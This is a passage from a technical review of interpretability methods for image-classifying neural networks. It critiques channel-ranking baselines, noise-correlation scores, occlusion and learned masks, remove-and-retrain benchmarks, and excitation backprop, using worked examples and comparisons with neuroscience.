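The comparison methods come from APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation), which Konam (2017), in *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy*, a master's thesis on drones, had introduced shortly before. APPLE finds patches in the same way and then uses a separate classifier to name what they contain, such as a polar bear's nose or paw. It ranks channels by one of four quantities, all computed on the original image alone:

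| Baseline | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Activation matrix sum | Σ z[r, c], the channel's activations added up over positions |
| Activation matrix variance | The variance of z[r, c] over positions |
| Weight matrix sum | Σ w[r, c], the weights that the next layer applies to the channel, added up |
| Weight matrix variance | The variance of w[r, c] |

(Lengerich and colleagues print the two variances with the same missing factor.) Konam reasons that a channel may contribute strongly to later layers if it is very active or if those layers give it large weights, and that a high variance may indicate a pattern such as an edge. However, the weight sum keeps the signs, so a channel with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 scores 0, the same as a channel whose outgoing weights are all 0.

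The two weight baselines are the same for every photograph, so in the thesis Konam ranks only the channels that are active on the given image. Apart from this filter, the choice of channel doesn't depend on the image, which makes these baselines a useful test of the evaluation. If they do as well as the other methods, the evaluation can't be measuring which channels matter for a particular photograph.

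### Results on photographs of people

In their 2017 experiments, Lengerich and colleagues trained VGG-16 on the INRIA person dataset to detect whether a photograph contains a person. They had robot navigation in mind, where someone may need to know why a robot stopped. They used only layers 3 to 9, because patches from earlier layers were too small to be useful and those from later layers covered most of the image. For each image, they used each score to select 35 of the 2,048 channels in these layers.

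They evaluated the patches in two ways. Localisation is the share of selected patches that contain any part of the person, judged by eye. Accuracy is how well a small convolutional network, trained only on the selected patches, tells people from non-people. The results are averages over five test images:

| Score | Localisation, top 5 | Localisation, top 20 | Accuracy, top 5 | Accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
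| Precision | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| Correlation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.787 | 0.948 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.734 | 0.862 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.711 | 0.857 |

Lengerich and colleagues conclude that all the scores perform well and that precision slightly outperforms the baselines. The localisation figures for the top five are weak evidence for ranking the scores, because each figure is based on only 175 patches (35 from each of five images), and the gap between the best score (0.96) and the worst (0.91) is about nine patches. The weight baselines reach 0.94 and 0.91, even though they select channels without using the content of the photograph.

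One reason may be that the test is easy to pass, since a patch counts as correct if it contains even a single pixel of the person. In VGG-16, a unit's receptive field is 10 pixels across in layer 3 and 76 pixels across in layer 9. Konam's thesis describes a person classifier trained on the same dataset, with the photographs resized to 68 by 128 pixels. If the 2017 experiment kept that size, a layer-9 field is wider than the image, and a patch from that layer would almost certainly contain part of a person standing in the middle.

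The four baseline scores in the table above, 0.94, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91, are supposed to come from five photographs of people. Konam's thesis reports identical localisation scores for the same four baselines on ten photographs of polar bears. This may be a coincidence, but if the scores were carried over from the thesis, the new scores and the baseline scores come from different images, and comparing them means little.

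Neither study included randomly chosen channels. Konam, Quah and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*, added them in a larger test on 360 images of polar bears, dogs and people, using layers 5 to 7. Random channels had a localisation of 0.54, against 0.91 to 0.93 for the four baselines. The baselines therefore find the object more often than chance, although part of the gap could arise because they leave out silent channels, if the random picks included them. But the patch classifier's labels were hardly more reliable for the baselines than for random channels, with 61.4 per cent correct for the random patches and between 61.0 and 69.7 per cent for the others. Three of the 2017 authors worked on this study, but it tested neither correlation nor precision.

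The differences in accuracy are larger. With five patches per layer, precision did best, at 0.94, while correlation reached only 0.705, below three of the four baselines. With 20 patches, weight variance did best, at 0.948, followed by correlation at 0.931 and precision at 0.901. Because the ranking changes with the number of patches, these results aren't strong evidence for either precision or correlation.

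The small network's accuracy shows that the patches contain enough information for a new network to recognise a person, but not whether they influence the original network's output. The accuracy would be the same even if the original network ignored those patches and relied on something else in the photograph.

### Overlap between the rankings during training

Lengerich and colleagues also repeated the selection after each pass through the training data. Patches chosen by precision gave better accuracy than patches chosen by correlation after every pass. Early on, the small network trained on precision patches outperformed the full VGG-16, which later overtook it. They take this as a sign that precision can find generalisable features before the large network has learned to use them. A small network may also just learn an easy task quickly, and a control with random patches would help distinguish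 these explanations.

They measured the similarity of the two selections by the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in either. If each score picks five channels and they agree on three, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index rose during training, roughly in step with the network's accuracy. They interpret this to mean that the channels with influence and the channels with generalisable features become the same as the network learns.

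The growing overlap would be interesting if the correlation did measure influence, but it could also result from training leaving fewer channels active. Both scores effectively choose among active channels, because precision discards weak ones and the correlation of a silent channel is undefined. With fewer channels to choose from, even unrelated rankings will agree more often. Two random choices of five channels share 0.2 channels on average when drawn from 128, but 1.25 when drawn from 20. To rule this out, we would have to compare the overlap at each stage with the overlap expected by chance for that number of active channels.

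### The correlation as an angle between gradients

The paper does not derive a link between the correlation and influence. For small noise, a few lines of algebra show what the score measures.

Let pⱼ be the value of pixel j, which the noise changes to pⱼ(1 + εⱼ). The εⱼ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the activation and the output change almost linearly:

z ≈ z₀ + Σⱼ aⱼεⱼ, where aⱼ = pⱼ × ∂z/∂pⱼ

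o ≈ o₀ + Σⱼ bⱼεⱼ, where bⱼ = pⱼ × ∂o/∂pⱼ

Each aⱼ is the gradient of the activation with respect to a pixel, weighted by the pixel's value, and each bⱼ is the same for the output. Because the εⱼ are independent, the covariance of z and o is σ² Σ aⱼbⱼ, and their variances are σ² Σ aⱼ² and σ² Σ bⱼ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(z, o) ≈ Σ aⱼbⱼ / √( Σ aⱼ² × Σ bⱼ² )

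This is the cosine of the angle between the two weighted gradients, and the correlation over 50 copies estimates it. A channel therefore scores highly if pixel noise pushes it and the output in the same direction or in opposite directions, since the method ignores the sign.

None of the aⱼ includes the channel's own effect on the output. A unit that duplicates the output's calculation but has no outgoing weights has the same gradient as the output, so it scores 1, the highest possible value, even though its influence is 0.

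A unit can also score 0 even though it affects the output. Suppose unit u computes p₁, unit v computes p₂ − p₁, and the output is u + v. The output then equals p₂, which varies independently of p₁, so u scores 0. But when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 3, silencing u would lower the output from 3 to 2.

A channel can therefore score 1 without influencing the output, or score 0 while clearly influencing it. The abstract nevertheless states that the correlation selects "neurons that exert large influence over the network output". No experiment in the paper supports this claim, and the derivation suggests it holds only where channels that respond to the same pixels as the output also happen to feed into it.

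The noise level σ has dropped out of the result, so the score doesn't depend on how much the output varies. If the network's confidence that there is a person varies between 0.990 and 0.992 over the 50 copies, the correlations can be just as high as if it varied between 0.1 and 0.9. For the perfect network that Lengerich and colleagues imagine when they justify precision, the output wouldn't vary at all and the correlation would be 0/0 for every channel.

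Fifty runs are enough to score every channel, whereas silencing the 2,048 channels one at a time would take 2,048 runs per image. But one backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every unit in the network, which directly measures each unit's influence for small changes. When gradients are available, estimating an angle from 50 noisy copies takes more computation and gives a less relevant answer.

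### Scores for the ReLU gate

The invented gate h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5), in which a cue c determines whether a feature x gets through, is a good test case because we know which input does the gating. Take x = 3 with the cue present, and treat x and c as the two "pixels" that receive the noise. Then

h = 3(1 + ε₁) + 5(1 + ε₂) − 5 = 3 + 3ε₁ + 5ε₂

The vector of bⱼ values is (3, 5), and its length is √34, or about 5.83. The cue scores 5/5.83 = 0.86 and the feature scores 3/5.83 = 0.51. The cue ranks first, so the method appears to succeed.

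But the ranking has little to do with gating. If we replace the gate with the plain sum x + 5c, the scores are still 0.86 and 0.51, because the gate equals that sum near this input. An attention-like signal changes how much other inputs affect the output, and small noise around a single image can't reveal such a change if the gate stays open in every noisy copy.

The cue's score falls as the cue becomes more important. With x = 2, removing the cue lowers h by 2, and the cue scores 0.93. With x = 5, removing it lowers h by 5, but the cue scores 0.71, because more of the variation in h comes from the feature.

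When the cue is absent, c = 0, and multiplying it by 1 + ε₂ doesn't change it. Since the cue never varies, its correlation with anything is undefined. The output doesn't vary either, because h = ReLU(−2 + 3ε₁) stays at 0 unless ε₁ exceeds 0.67, which is almost seven standard deviations. The method therefore can't reveal the closed gate in this image, which someone looking for attention would want to find.

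Adding noise to the pixels instead of multiplying them would make c vary, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would open the gate in only about one copy in 20,000. We would need copies in which the cue appears and disappears while x also changes.

In a photograph, independent noise in each pixel is even less likely to resemble a cue. In a unit that averages 100 equally bright pixels, the 10 per cent noise shrinks to 1 per cent. The copies differ in grain, but all of them still show the person's arms and face. The correlations therefore show which channels share the output's sensitivity to grain, and this may differ from what makes the network detect a person.

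### High correlations by chance

With 50 copies and hundreds of channels, some correlations will be high by chance. To see how high, suppose a layer has 512 channels, as layers 8 and 9 of VGG-16 do, and that the channels vary independently of each other and of the output.

If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of their correlation over n copies is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.146 for n = 50. The largest of 512 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.04, which corresponds to 3.04 × 0.146 = 0.44 on the transformed scale, or a correlation of about 0.42.

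That is the highest positive correlation, but the score uses the absolute value, so strong negative correlations also count and the typical maximum rises to about 0.44. The fifth-highest score would be about 0.36. All five selected channels could thus have correlations that seem meaningful even if none of them is related to the output.

Real effects can easily be smaller than this. If the output is the sum of 100 channels that vary independently and by equal amounts, each channel has a correlation of 1/√100 = 0.1 with the output. With 50 copies, these channels would be hard to distinguish from unrelated ones, even though they all influence the output. With 1,000 copies, the largest correlation arising by chance among 512 unrelated channels would typically fall to about 0.10.

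Lengerich and colleagues don't list the correlations of the channels they selected, so it is unclear how many exceed the chance level. That level is only a rough guide, because real channels respond to the same pixels and aren't independent. A better way to estimate it is to shuffle the 50 outputs among the copies, recompute all the correlations and note the highest, then repeat many times. Shuffling removes any relationship between the channels and the output but preserves the correlations among the channels.

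### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated a very similar measure, called choice probability, for years. When an animal repeatedly judges the same ambiguous stimulus, a neuron's activity often varies with the animal's choice. Choice probability measures the strength of this relation, with 0.5 meaning no relation. A high choice probability does not by itself show that a neuron helps to make the decision.

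Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, tested this inference in simulations where they knew each neuron's true weight in the decision. They simulated 1,000 neurons that responded to the direction of self-motion, giving the first half a weight of 1 and the second half a weight of 0. The second half still had choice probabilities different from 0.5, as long as their random fluctuations were correlated with those of the first half. In another simulation, without correlations between the two halves, the second half's choice probabilities differed from 0.5 only when its neurons had some weight, and grew with that weight.

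A formula in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* shows why this happens. If the decision is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, the correlation of neuron k with the decision is

C(k) = Σⱼ V(k, j) w(j) / ( σ(k) × σ(decision) )

where w(j) is the weight of neuron j, V(k, j) is the covariance of neurons k and j, and σ stands for a standard deviation. The neuron's own weight w(k) is only one term in the sum. If it is zero, the other terms remain. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* draws a similar conclusion from earlier theoretical work, namely that even a large choice probability mainly tells us which other neurons a neuron is connected to.

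Resampling the input makes shared fluctuations, which are a nuisance in the brain, unavoidable. The noise enters at the pixels, so any two channels that respond to the same pixels will fluctuate together.

Such correlations can still be useful. Gu and colleagues compared both explanations with recordings from monkeys and found that selective weighting of neurons fitted the recordings better than correlated noise alone. They could do this because they had measured how the neurons' noise was correlated and had data on the animals' behaviour. A ranking of channels by their correlation with the output includes neither kind of evidence.

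The formula also suggests a partial remedy. If we know the covariances among all the channels, we can solve for the weights, which amounts to regressing the output on every channel at once. But this requires more copies than channels. With 50 copies and 512 channels, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

### Later work on ranking channels

Few papers seem to follow up directly on the resampling method. The closest is *PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021), which also ranks channels by their correlation with a class score, but over different photographs of a class rather than noisy copies of one photograph. *PCACE* keeps the whole grid of activations, compresses it with principal component analysis, and then searches for transformations of the activations and the score that maximize their correlation. It can therefore find nonlinear relations, but the search also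 raises chance correlations, so *PCACE* needs a shuffled control even more than the resampling method does.

In 2021, Casacuberta and colleagues applied this method to ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with 300 images per class. The highest-ranked channels mostly did not respond to the main object. For the class "Egyptian cat", the second-ranked channel in ResNet-18's first layer was consistently most active on whatever was next to the cat, while a channel that consistently responded to the cat itself ranked last. They take this as evidence that channels encode more than the class object. The network might use the surroundings, or a channel for sofas might vary with the score because cats on sofas are easier to recognise for some other reason. They leave removing the top-ranked channels to future work.

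Research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting parts of them, has checked more thoroughly whether easily computed scores match the effect of removal. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) deleted each of the 4,224 channels of a VGG-16 trained on bird species in turn and recorded how the network's loss changed. They considered weight size, average activation, and the information that a channel's activation carries about the correct label, which is the closest of these to a correlation. Their own score, the size of the activation multiplied by the gradient, guided pruning better than weights or activations did. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) likewise found that, on a ResNet-18, gradient-based scores matched the ranking obtained by removal more closely than weight size did.

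Recent work gives another reason to doubt the APPLE weight baselines. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest 10 per cent of a network's weights with the 10 per cent whose removal affected accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for unrelated rankings. The paper studied single weights, so its result doesn't transfer directly to sums over a channel. Still, if weight size is such a weak guide to importance, a localisation of 0.94 for channels chosen by their weights reflects how the localisation test works more than how important those channels are.

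Konam's thesis proposed measuring how far classification accuracy drops on altered images, and Konam and colleagues suggested blocking out the selected patches and checking whether the class score changes. A more direct test of activation-output correlation would be to silence the five top-ranked channels in a layer and compare the change in output with the change from silencing five random active channels.

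## Covering and replacing parts of the image

The resampling method adds a little noise to every pixel, so every object in a photograph stays recognisable. To find out whether a network needs one of those objects, we can cover it and run the network again. If the output changes, the covering caused the change, which we could not conclude from a correlation. We have to decide which pixels to cover and what to replace them with, and the choice of replacement causes most of the difficulties.

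### Occlusion maps

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a photograph and ran an eight-layer classifier at each position of the square. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity of one channel in the last convolutional layer, summed across the channel's spatial positions. They used the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This gives two maps, one for the class and one for the channel.

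Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three photographs. In the first, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the maps agree. Covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the channel responded most to text on the car, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the class. In the third photograph, the channel responded to faces, while the class depended on a dog. They attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of several channels.

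The class map shows which regions the output depends on, and the channel map shows which regions affect the channel. Even where the maps agree, they don't show that the output depends on the channel, because a channel with no outgoing weights can still respond to a region the output depends on.

Disagreement doesn't rule out influence either. The text on the car might activate one channel that raises the "car" score by 2 and another that lowers it by 2. Covering the text would then leave the score unchanged, but silencing the first channel alone would lower it by 2.

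A sliding square also covers only one place at a time. If a network needs just one of a dog's eyes, covering either eye alone has no effect and the map shows neither. Covering regions in pairs avoids this. It can also reveal gating, because it shows whether the effect of a feature depends on a cue, as it does in the gate h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5). But a grid of 28 by 28 positions has 306,936 pairs, so researchers would need some idea of which pairs to cover.

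### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the sliding square with a search. Their mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely. If r is the replacement, the edited image at pixel u is

m(u) × x(u) + (1 − m(u)) × r(u)

With blur as the replacement, the mask instead controls how strongly the blur acts at each pixel. The search can look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score f of a class, or for the smallest region that is enough to preserve it:

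deletion: minimise λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(edited image)

preservation: minimise λ Σ m(u) − f(edited image)

The constant λ sets the penalty for each pixel. The search starts from a blurred disc in the middle of the image and follows the gradient of this total for 300 steps.

Deletion and preservation masks select different regions when regions interact. For the gate with x = 4 and the cue present, covering either the feature or the cue brings the output to 0, so the smallest deletion mask covers only one of them, while the preservation mask has to keep both. Someone who computed only deletion masks might find the cue and miss the feature it gates. If the output is instead the larger of two equal inputs, the deletion mask has to cover both and the preservation mask keeps only one.

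In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi tested GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, and found that its predictions depended on images in ways people might not expect. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Covering a truck's back bumper, which another method had highlighted, raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

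The search can also find masks that have little to do with the objects. One mask, which used a constant colour as the replacement, sharply lowered the score by drawing unnatural, hard-edged shapes in the sky, but left the pole it should have deleted. Another added swirls along the rim of a cup. To discourage these patterns, Fong and Vedaldi penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, computed the mask on a coarse grid before enlarging it, and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step. Because of these restrictions, the masks worked poorly on very small objects.

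### Extremal perturbations

There is no natural value for λ. Raising it gives a smaller region, and masks computed with different values are hard to compare. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the area. For each fraction a of the image, they search for the smooth mask m(a) of that area that keeps the class score highest when everything else is blurred. They then report the smallest area that preserves the original score:

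a* = min { a : f(image edited by m(a)) ≥ f(original image) }

To keep the mask to a set area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by a one for each pixel the mask should keep. Suppose an image has five pixels and the mask should keep two. If the mask's values are 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.2, sorting gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, here 0.22, times a large weight. Sorting discards the positions, so the penalty controls how many pixels the mask keeps without affecting which ones.

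Fong and colleagues state that no smaller mask can reach the original score. This would be true if the search always found the best mask, but gradient descent may find a worse one. They also tried only six areas, from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, so an a* of 20 per cent could mean that 11 per cent would have been enough.

In 2019 they also tested whether showing VGG-16 more of an image ever lowers the score. For 98.45 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to a*. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, an image with an a* of 10 per cent or less passes this test automatically, because there is at most one smaller area to compare. The search also picks whichever pixels help most, so the result doesn't show that revealing an arbitrary region would help.

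In one example, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than the whole image did. The rest of the image may have been lowering the score, or the blur that replaced it may have raised the score. A score from one kind of replacement isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Selecting channels instead of pixels

Fong and colleagues ran the same search on the 528 channels of an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet. The mask now has one number per channel, which multiplies that channel's activations at every position, and the area constraint limits how many channels the mask keeps.

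In their illustrated example, 25 channels were enough to keep the class score at or above its original value while the mask set the other 503 to about zero. The score rose steadily as they allowed more channels. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class and took the channel with the highest average as the most important for that class. Images reconstructed from two such channels looked specific to their classes.

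This experiment changes the channels directly, so it gives evidence about their influence that an occlusion map can't. Rescaling a channel also doesn't affect the selection. But the evidence is mostly illustrations, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen channels.

A set of channels that preserves the score can leave out channels that matter. Suppose four channels contribute 5, 3, 2 and −6 to a score of 4. Keeping only the first gives 5, so the search would report that one channel is enough. But silencing the second channel in the intact network would lower the score from 4 to 1. The search misses this because the mask also removes the channel contributing −6, so the other positive channels are no longer needed to offset it.

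Fong and colleagues also draw heat maps by adding up the selected channels' activations at each position. Rescaling affects these heat maps, as it does any sum of raw activations.

### Latent attention masks

Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, start from a property of explicit attention: if a network ignores part of its input, we can replace that part without changing the output much. They look for parts of the input with this property in networks that have no attention layer. Their mask A has the opposite meaning to Fong and Vedaldi's, with 1 marking a pixel that can be replaced completely. With η as the replacement and F as the network, the edited image and the quantity to minimise are

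x̃ = A × η + (1 − A) × x

average over η of [ L(F(x̃), F(x)) − β × mean(A) ]

L measures how much the output has changed, and β sets the reward for replacing more of the image. A small auxiliary network can learn to produce a mask for any image, or the search can optimise a mask for a single image. Because L compares the whole output, the mask also preserves regions that keep the probabilities of other classes low.

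Their most detailed test used handwritten digits 12 pixels across, placed at random on a black 28-by-28-pixel background. The classifier had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and η was a random training image. The masks marked a patch around each digit as important, along with a faint background grid that was the same for every image. Grimm and colleagues infer that the classifier first detects a digit somewhere in the image, then attends to that region to identify the digit.

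When the researchers moved smaller digits around the image, the classifier's accuracy fell towards the edges, where the grid was weakest. They then trained a new classifier on images whose bottom right corner never contained a digit. The grid disappeared from that corner, and the new classifier did badly on digits placed there.

The replacement images offer a simpler explanation. Each one contains a digit, so replacing the whole background would put a second digit in the picture. Keeping only a sparse grid of black pixels breaks up that second digit. Neither the replacement images nor the training images have digits in the bottom right corner, so the grid would disappear there and the classifier would fail on digits placed there. Neither effect requires a second stage that directs attention. A more direct test would add the same stray stroke to images with and without a digit elsewhere, and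 check whether the digit reduces the stroke's effect on the class scores.

On CIFAR-10, the masks highlighted typical parts of each class, such as birds' tail feathers and ships' masts. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that masks from the auxiliary network follow the predicted class closely and vary less with the individual image. When they tested the method on news articles, some of the mask's highest-ranked words weren't in the article, which they attribute to the auxiliary network's limited capacity. An auxiliary network can evidently learn what usually matters for a class but miss what mattered for a particular input. Masks optimised separately for each image followed the image's subject more closely.

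### What replaces the covered pixels

All these methods need something to put in place of the original pixels, and the gate shows how much this can matter. With x = 4 and the cue present, the output is 4. The table shows what happens when we cover only the cue:

| Replacement for the cue | Value of c | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Something halfway | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
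| Patches from other images, half of them with the cue | 0 or 1 | 2 on average | 2 |
| Generated content that restores the cue | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network and image, but each replacement tests something different. A grey patch tests how the network responds to a flat grey area, which may introduce edges of its own. Blur removes fine detail but leaves colour and rough shape, so it would hardly change the output of a network that recognises a meadow by its green. Noise adds texture, and patches from other photographs can add evidence for other classes. Generated content is a second model's prediction of what belongs in the covered area. If that model predicts the object we covered, we learn nothing about whether the network needed it.

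Replacing part of the image with new content can reveal a closed gate, which removing content can't. With x = 4 and no cue, the gate is closed and the output is 0. A blank patch changes nothing, but a patch that contains the cue raises the output to 4.

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi checked whether their masks depended on what replaced the covered pixels. They learned masks using blur, simplified them into plain outlines, and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with a constant colour, noise or blur as the replacement. All three quickly lowered the class probability as the outlines grew, so the masks' effect wasn't specific to blur. However, the paper describes no control with random outlines of the same size, which might also have lowered the probability.

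They also compared grey and blurred occlusion by how often the most sensitive point fell on the right object, in about 20,000 photographs. Blur did slightly better, at 45.4 per cent against 44.5 for grey. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement, because the grey patches were squares with hard edges and the blurred ones were discs with soft edges, according to Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials*. The learned masks did worse than both, at 37.5 per cent.

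More recent work still has to choose a replacement by judgement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four generative models for removing objects from photographs used by a seal detector. Two often gave unrealistic or incomplete results and a third was inconsistent, so the study chose Stable Diffusion based on visual inspection. An image that looks natural to a person may still be unusual for the detector. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) learns preservation masks with a blurred replacement but scores them with a grey one. This makes it harder for a mask to score well only because of the replacement used in training, but the network's input is still an object on a grey background.

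### Retraining on the altered images

A network trained on ordinary photographs may fail on a partly grey one because the grey hides information the network needs, or because the network has never seen such an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

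They turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the pixels that a method's map ranked highest in each training and test image, then trained new networks from scratch. The further the networks' accuracy fell, the better the map. In the 2018 results, maps from plain gradients and two related methods did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random. When Hooker and colleagues instead kept the highest-ranked pixels and replaced the others, the methods' results hardly differed.

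Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion or learned masks. ROAR also has a more basic limitation for anyone who wants to know what a particular network relies on, because it measures new networks, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge and *GANMEX* (2020) points out. Suppose the original network recognises horses by a watermark, and a map correctly highlights the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the correct map a bad score.

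Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring a map before using it to choose pixels usually improved its score. The version they presented at a 2026 workshop is the most informative recent evaluation of these tests. Blurring a map without consulting the network can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the score. Yet it did in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal. Another smoothing filter improved the score in 74. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to remove some of its biases, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small.

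The shape of the removed region seems to explain this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, without using any information about a network. The retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy with the scattered pixels removed and 28 per cent with the rectangle removed. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely fill in scattered gaps, but a rectangle may remove the whole bird. The shape of the removed region may also explain part of the 2018 results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects.

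Learned masks are smooth by design, so ROAR is likely to favour them. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than a method with finer maps, and smoothing the finer maps removed most of the difference. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

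## Tracing information flow through the layers

Covering part of an image can show that the output depends on that part, but not which units transmit the information. Some methods try to find the route by following a quantity from layer to layer. This may be a probability, a reconstructed activation, a number of bits or a statistical dependence on a chosen variable. The network computes none of these, so whether they measure "flow" depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

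### Excitation backprop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, give the output unit for a class a probability of 1 and divide it among the units in the layer below. Those units divide their shares in the same way, down to a layer that the researcher chooses. If a(j) is the activation of unit j and w(j, i) is the weight from unit j to unit i above it, the fraction of its probability that i passes to j is

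P(j | i) = a(j) w(j, i) / Σₖ a(k) w(k, i)

The sum includes only units k with nonnegative weights, and units with negative weights receive nothing. A unit's total is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. Adding these totals over channels at each position gives a map. We can also think of a unit's total as the probability that a random walk from the output down through the network passes through that unit.

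Suppose a unit has three inputs and no constant term:

| Input | Activation | Weight | Product | Probability received | Output after silencing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −2 | −6 | 0 | 8 |

The products add up to 2, which is the unit's output. Silencing A or B lowers the output to 0, while silencing C, which reduces its activation from 3 to 0, raises the output to 8. C therefore has the largest effect but receives no probability, and A and B receive 0.5 each whether or not C is silenced.

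This is a serious loss when looking for attention-like signals, because inhibition is an easy way to build a gate. For example, in h = ReLU(x − 5n), n is 1 if a distractor is present and 0 otherwise. With x = 4 and n = 0, all the probability goes to x. With n = 1, h is 0, and a unit with zero activation receives no probability to pass on. In either case, n never appears on the map, even though it controls the gate. In the earlier gate, h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5), the cue does appear, with a share of 5/9 when x = 4. Whether the method finds a controlling unit therefore depends on the sign of the weight the network happens to use for the control signal.

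Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that activations are never negative and that a higher activation means greater confidence that a feature is present. An input with a negative weight can then only lower the activation of the unit above it, so they exclude it. This makes sense for finding the evidence for a class, but not for finding what controls how that evidence is used.

The rule avoids the two faults of raw activation maps, since rescaling a channel leaves every product the same and changing the readout changes the probabilities.

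A contrastive version includes inhibition at the top layer but not below it. For the class "elephant", it adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output unit whose weights have their signs reversed, and subtracts that unit's probabilities from the elephant unit's. If the unit in the table were the output, the reversed unit would give all its probability to C, and the differences would be 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The method passes these signed values down and sets negative values in the final map to zero.

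In the 2016 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave each method a target object and counted a hit if the map's highest point fell on that object or within 15 pixels of it. The table gives the accuracy for GoogLeNet in per cent. The difficult images contain a small target and at least one object of another category.

| Method | PASCAL VOC 2007, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
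| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Plain excitation backprop did about as well as the gradient, so most of the improvement came from the contrast. Adding contrast to the older deconvolution method also raised its accuracy on the difficult VOC images from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. But the plain version of excitation backprop was better for drawing a box around an image's main object, with an error of 38.7 per cent compared with 57.0 for the contrastive version, because the contrastive version tends to highlight only an object's most distinctive part.

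These scores measure how well a map locates objects, but the network may rely on something other than the object. Zhang and colleagues count a map for "sink" as a failure when it peaks on the tap, although a network that has mostly seen the two together may use the tap to detect sinks. They also trained a network to predict tags for stock photographs, and its map for "father" concentrated on the child. This suggests that the network uses the child to predict "father", which they could have tested by covering the child and checking whether the "father" score fell.

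### Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow

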